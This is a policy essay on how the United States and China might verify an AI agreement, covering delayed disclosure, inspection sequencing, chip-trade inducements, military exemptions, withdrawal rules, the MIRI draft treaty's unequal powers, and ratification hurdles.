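In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing much more AI research on its own or an unusual jump in chip use, and slow specified work if those signs appear. Neither country would have to give up anything now. But the leading country would probably see the signs first, so it would want the slowdown to apply to both at once.

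Delayed disclosure is simpler. A state hands over fingerprints of its records immediately and the records themselves months later, when the secrets in them are worth less. In the earlier example, a leader with k at 3 refused a deal that leaked 2 units but would have accepted a leak of up to about 1.7. If the leaked methods lose half their value every six months, a three-month delay reduces the leak to 1.4, and the leader would accept the deal. New START included a similar delay. Each side gave the other flight data from an equal number of missile tests, up to five a year, in the year after the tests.

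A three-month delay in disclosure favors the leader, whose secrets are worth most while they are new. But 32,000 chips can finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, so the verifier could learn of the run only after it ends. Delay is therefore reasonable for details such as cluster layouts, but the verifier needs counts of chips and compute promptly.

### Less sensitive sites first

Inspectors could begin with data center halls that hold older chips, or with data centers that only run finished models for customers. The Carnegie Endowment suggests an even less intrusive start, in which each government shares selected information about new threats and ways to detect dangerous abilities in models. Nongovernmental meetings would cover less sensitive topics. Carnegie notes that technical research on frontier AI safety is more established in the United States, so China might learn more at first. But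 methods for testing models are less useful to a competitor than methods for training them.

If monitoring started at unimportant sites, a forbidden run would take place somewhere else. Scher and colleagues instead start with the largest clusters. In their timetable, monitoring begins on the first day at clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, by day 10 at those above 1,000 and by day 100 at those above 100. Monitoring would reach the smallest covered clusters only after two years, even though the treaty text gives parties just 120 days to register everything. Most chips are in a few very large sites, so this order would cover most of the world's AI compute quickly. It would also send foreign inspectors to the leaders' best data centers before anyone had tested the procedures.

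The two orders can be combined. Inspectors could count chips at the largest sites from the start, since chip counts reveal little about how to build a model. They could first try out their checks of code and training data at sites where a mistake would do less harm.

### Chips and trade as inducements

The United States could license more chip sales to China in return for checks on where the chips go and how their owners use them. IAPS identifies checks on exported chips that could be in place within about a year, and expects they could also help monitor a future international agreement. The Commerce Department, exporters or accredited outside auditors could carry them out. Because the checks would be a condition of sale, they would bind only the buyer. They would become more reciprocal if the same auditors applied the same procedure in American data centers.

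The MIRI draft gives states a reason to join by normally allowing AI chip sales between parties but not to outsiders. By joining, China would gain access to chips that Washington now withholds. Every transfer of chipmaking equipment, however, would need the consent of both the United States and China. Washington could keep Chinese factories from buying advanced machines, and Beijing could likewise block shipments of Dutch machines to American factories.

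American conservatives would probably resist exchanging chips for inspections. The Heritage Foundation (2026) wanted to judge the September summit by whether it strengthened American leverage, made China carry out its earlier commitments and avoided strategic concessions. Selling chips first and inspecting later would fail that test. Releasing chips in small batches as China met its obligations would do better, though Heritage might still call them a concession. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that critics also suspect Beijing will use AI talks mainly to object to export controls.

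Tariffs and other trade measures offer more to bargain with, since each country can do the other serious harm. According to NCAFP's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026), both governments recognized this after the escalations of 2025, and their present truce rests on it. But Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, notes that the September summit extended the truce by only two months, which is less time than a 90-day training run. If AI inspections depended on the truce, a dispute over farm goods could end them. Trade concessions may help get an agreement signed, but the inspections should continue even if the concessions lapse.

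### Shared benefits

States with little computing power could gain from a shared pool of chips or from access to medical and scientific models. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes both kinds of benefit. It lets members run existing models under supervision, allows safe specialized systems such as self-driving cars, and suggests pooling resources so that fewer countries need their own complete AI programs.

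A small pool of shared compute would not change much. If the United States and China each contributed 1 percent of their compute, other countries would have about 160,000 H100-equivalents to share, or about 4 percent of what is already installed outside the two leading states. The pool would help a country with almost no chips far more than it would help France or South Korea, whose consent might be harder to get.

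### Military exemptions

Governments guard military computing more closely than commercial computing, and leading states might never sign a treaty that gives it no special treatment. But an exemption legally open to every party would benefit only the great powers if they alone have large military clusters and the owner decides which sites qualify.

If each party could exempt 5 percent of its chips, China could keep about 100,000 H100-equivalents from inspectors and the United States about 700,000. In 90 days, China's exempt chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the United States' about 2 × 10²⁷. A country with 2,000 chips could exempt 100, too few to perform even 10²⁴ FLOP in that time.

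Exempting a fixed number of chips would be fairer. With 3,200 exempt chips, any state would need about two and a half years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in secret. But those chips would pass 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, in nine days. A treaty with a low training limit can therefore allow almost no exemptions.

The MIRI draft would apply lighter checks to sensitive sites rather than exempting them. These sites would rely more on automated devices and admit foreign inspectors less often, but someone would still have to confirm that no forbidden training took place there. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other states might find this unfair. It would be less unfair than an exemption, as long as the devices at a military site count chips and compute as accurately as those elsewhere.

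Fujimoto and Benz would begin by monitoring compute only for military AI. They argue that this may be more workable than monitoring compute for general-purpose models, which raises objections about innovation, privacy and competitiveness, provided that research confirms a strong link between compute and military risk. Their approach would spare companies, but it would rely on each government to say which of its computing is military. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggests a more modest step, an official dialogue on military uses that builds on the 2024 statement about nuclear weapons.

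### President Johnson's offer of 1967

The United States once volunteered for inspections that the treaty it was negotiating would have spared it. In 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union were drafting the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would exempt their civilian nuclear plants from IAEA inspection. West Germany, Japan, Italy and other American allies with nuclear industries feared that inspections would disrupt their plants and expose trade secrets, while their American competitors would face neither problem.

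On 2 December 1967, President Lyndon Johnson offered to let the agency inspect all American nuclear activities except those with "direct national security significance", once the treaty's inspections applied to other states. Britain made a similar offer within days, and the other three recognized nuclear powers, including China, later concluded voluntary agreements.

The American agreement took 13 years to come into force, in December 1980. Washington had signed it in 1977, and the Senate approved it in 1980. The United States gives the agency a list of eligible civilian facilities, and the agency chooses which ones to inspect, but Washington can remove a facility from the list. More than 200 facilities have been eligible. The agency has inspected only a handful at a time, because its budget is limited and it learns little by checking whether a country with thousands of warheads is diverting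 civilian fuel. From 1994, it also inspected some plutonium and uranium that Washington had declared surplus to its weapons program.

The offer addressed the allies' complaint about burdens, at least on paper, since an American plant could now face the same inspectors as a German one. But it didn't limit American weapons or give anyone more confidence about them. A similar offer on AI would have the same weakness, made worse because commercial and military data centers may contain identical chips, while a civilian reactor is easy to tell from a warhead. A state could therefore move a forbidden run to an excluded site.

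A leading state may accept inspection to get other countries to sign. President Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear sites to inspection because Washington wanted its allies to sign the Nonproliferation Treaty, and they objected to being the only ones inspected. Countries whose signatures matter to an AI agreement could make the same demand, and could insist that the leading state have no right to remove sites from the inspection list.

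### Leaving the agreement

Arms control treaties usually let a party withdraw if its supreme interests are at stake. The INF Treaty required six months' notice, and New START required three. Three months is long enough to complete a large AI training run. By the MIRI draft's figures, 100,000 H100 chips would exceed the draft's training limit in less than three hours.

The draft therefore requires 12 months' notice. Before it leaves, a state must also destroy its covered chips and chipmaking equipment or move them to a place outside its territory that the treaty's governing council approves. At about $31,000 per H100-equivalent, this would cost the United States some $430 billion in chips alone and China about $60 billion. Scher and colleagues say they found no withdrawal terms this strict in earlier treaties. It is unclear who would make either country comply, especially since both sit on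 the council and the draft does not suspend a departing member's vote.

Easy exit favors the state with the most chips and the best methods, because it can resume work fastest. A less demanding rule would let a departing state keep its chips but require the monitoring devices to stay on throughout the notice period. The other side would then see a race restart and could respond, although the rule could not prevent the race.

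### The MIRI draft as a package

These terms affect one another, and the MIRI draft treaty shows them together. It would be open to every country and last indefinitely. Besides limiting training, it would restrict research into better algorithms and more efficient chips. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern it. Under the council, a technical body with a director-general would track chips, review training runs and classify research. In an emergency, the director-general could change the training limits for up to 30 days without the council's agreement.

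Whistleblowers and their families would have a right to asylum. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in some organizations. If a state still seemed to be building superhuman AI, any party could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on the hardware. The other parties would agree not to treat such a response as aggression.

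The limits on training are the same for everyone. The powers are not.

| Matter | United States and China | Other parties |
|---|---|---|
| Seat on the council | From the start | Only if the council admits them |
| Approval of a permitted but monitored training run | Needs inspectors from both countries | Needs inspectors from both countries |
| Information the technical body collects | All of it, unfiltered | What the body or the council decides to share |
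| Surprise inspection of a suspicious site at home | Can veto it | Cannot veto it |
| Council finding that the state broke the rules | Can block it | Cannot block it |
| Amendments | Each can block them | Can only recommend them |
| Regular budget | Pay for it | Pay nothing unless they join the council |

The United States and China bind each other tightly in routine matters. A Chinese inspector could stop a medium-sized training run in California, and an American one could do the same in Shanghai. But when one suspects the other of hiding a site, an inspection needs the suspect's vote. If the suspect refuses, the accuser would have to rely on its own intelligence and then on threats, and striking a nuclear power's data centers is far more dangerous than striking a small state's. The two countries are therefore bound less strictly than others on hidden sites, where cheating is most likely.

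The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council votes to stop it within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that vote. To copy this rule, the MIRI council would need more members, since excluding the United States and China would leave nobody to vote. Members might also leave the power to request inspections unused, as the convention's members did with challenge inspections for its first 25 years.

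Scher and colleagues defend the two-member council by arguing that it reflects who leads in AI and lets the rules change quickly. They also accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist.

### A more modest joint paper

Shih and colleagues, whose paper the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026, ask for much less, with no cap on training and no new council. The twelve authors come from China, the United States and Europe. They examine how governments could turn a broad safety goal into a specific claim that outsiders can check. They describe three complementary ways to check it, which rely roughly on auditors and inspectors (oversight), cryptographic evidence (proof) and devices in data centers (infrastructure).

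Scher and colleagues ask what would be enough to prevent superhuman AI, and accept that no government is ready to sign the treaty this would require. Shih and colleagues look instead for terms both countries could accept, which they leave to further research, testing and talks with public authorities and industry. They do not rule out stricter measures, since they present their work as preparation for more capable systems that may need them.

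A government could take up the joint paper's research program without legislative approval and without deciding whether it wants a treaty. The research would also help the more ambitious MIRI plan, whose third stage requires verification methods that both countries have tested. But joint research alone binds nobody, and a leader could keep supporting it for years instead of accepting a limit.

### What the two governments have asked for

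Neither government has published conditions for accepting inspections. The clearest American statement on restraint came from Vice President JD Vance, whom Cankaya and colleagues quote. Asked about pausing dangerous AI development, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause as well. This suggests that evidence of Chinese restraint would matter in Washington. Past promises have not been enough. In testimony to a commission that advises Congress, Lohn (2026) recalled that President Barack Obama's talks with Xi had raised hopes that China might give up cyberspying for commercial gain, and said that such optimism has since faded.

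In May, Bessent described a narrower aim for the new dialogue, which was to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Both leaders could pursue that goal by restricting other people without accepting limits themselves. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, spoke more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety and of checking the brakes before setting off. The official Chinese announcement gave no details of the talks' scope. Still, Asia Society notes that Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the May summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement.

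### Developers' staff and the promised audits

Some of the pressure for verification comes from inside the companies. In a July 2026 appeal, leading figures at AI developers asked Washington only for the means to slow down, a request that is easier for a competitor to sign than a demand to slow down.

IFP, a Washington think tank, likewise combines caution with competition. It wants the US government to use the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and draw up joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI abilities. It also asks Congress to secure enough electricity for the United States to stay ahead. Amodo, which builds verification hardware and so has a commercial interest, says such tools might confirm, for example, that certain chips run only finished models, that a company is using the model that passed its tests, or that a training run follows the agreed code.

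AI companies also promised audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments they signed on 29 September 2026.

On their own, these audits would do little to reassure Beijing. They are an arrangement between American companies and the US government, so Chinese officials could not check the evidence or confirm that the auditors counted chips and FLOP. The UN Scientific Advisory Board holds that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. Wagman similarly argues that independent evaluators inside companies can address problems within a laboratory but not suspicion between rival states.

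California's SB 53 goes further. It lets companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose evidence, and it gives public bodies the power to check their claims, as GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains. A first international step could build on either arrangement. Auditors could store fingerprints of each company's chip inventories and training records now, so that a future verifier could confirm that nobody had altered them. China could require the same of its companies, and each country could then send a few auditors to observe the other's audits.

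Even rivals within one country find mutual checks difficult. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models.

### Ratification in the United States

Koopmanschap and Barten warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop a regime before technical ones do. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 can defeat it if all 100 vote. The INF Treaty passed by 93 to 5 in 1988 and New START by 71 to 26 in 2010, but in 1999 the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban by 51 votes to 48.

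A president can also make commitments without a treaty. Congress approved the first limits on Soviet and American missile launchers in 1972 by ordinary legislation, which needs only a majority in each house. A president can also make a political commitment alone, as Obama did in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, but Trump left that deal three years later. A 1961 law, however, requires a treaty or an act of Congress for any obligation that limits American armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way. Whether AI chips count as armaments is debatable, but a regime that admits foreign inspectors to private data centers would need legislation either way.

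Ratification can also undo equal terms. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 on condition that no sample taken in the United States would leave the country for analysis. The 1998 law implementing the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, a right the convention gives to no member. Senators could demand the same exemptions from an AI agreement, and China would then have strong reason to claim them too. The United States and China could guard against this by agreeing that neither is bound until both have adopted their implementing laws and shown them to each other.

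### What other states would want

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries agreed to give up nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty promised them access to civilian nuclear technology and committed the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. Many members complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their commitments. A similar bargain on AI would meet more suspicion, particularly if it began as an effort by two leading states to keep other countries from getting powerful models.

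Some of these countries have bargaining power because the regime could not track new chips without their governments' help. Scher and colleagues note that one Taiwanese company makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, one Dutch company makes all the machines that print their finest patterns, and two or three firms dominate the specialized memory that AI chips need. Taiwan's position is the most awkward, because Beijing does not recognize it as a state. The MIRI draft suggests copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, in which it accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

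A country with almost no chips might be satisfied with a supply of them for permitted uses. The Netherlands, South Korea or Japan could ask for a seat on the council and a vote on amendments. Countries with neither chips nor factories would have more reason to ask for digital fingerprints of the leaders' records, so that Washington and Beijing could not quietly settle a violation between themselves. All of these countries would benefit from a rule that neither Washington nor Beijing can veto an inspection on its own territory. The two would find this rule the hardest to accept, though each would also gain the right to inspections that the other could not veto.
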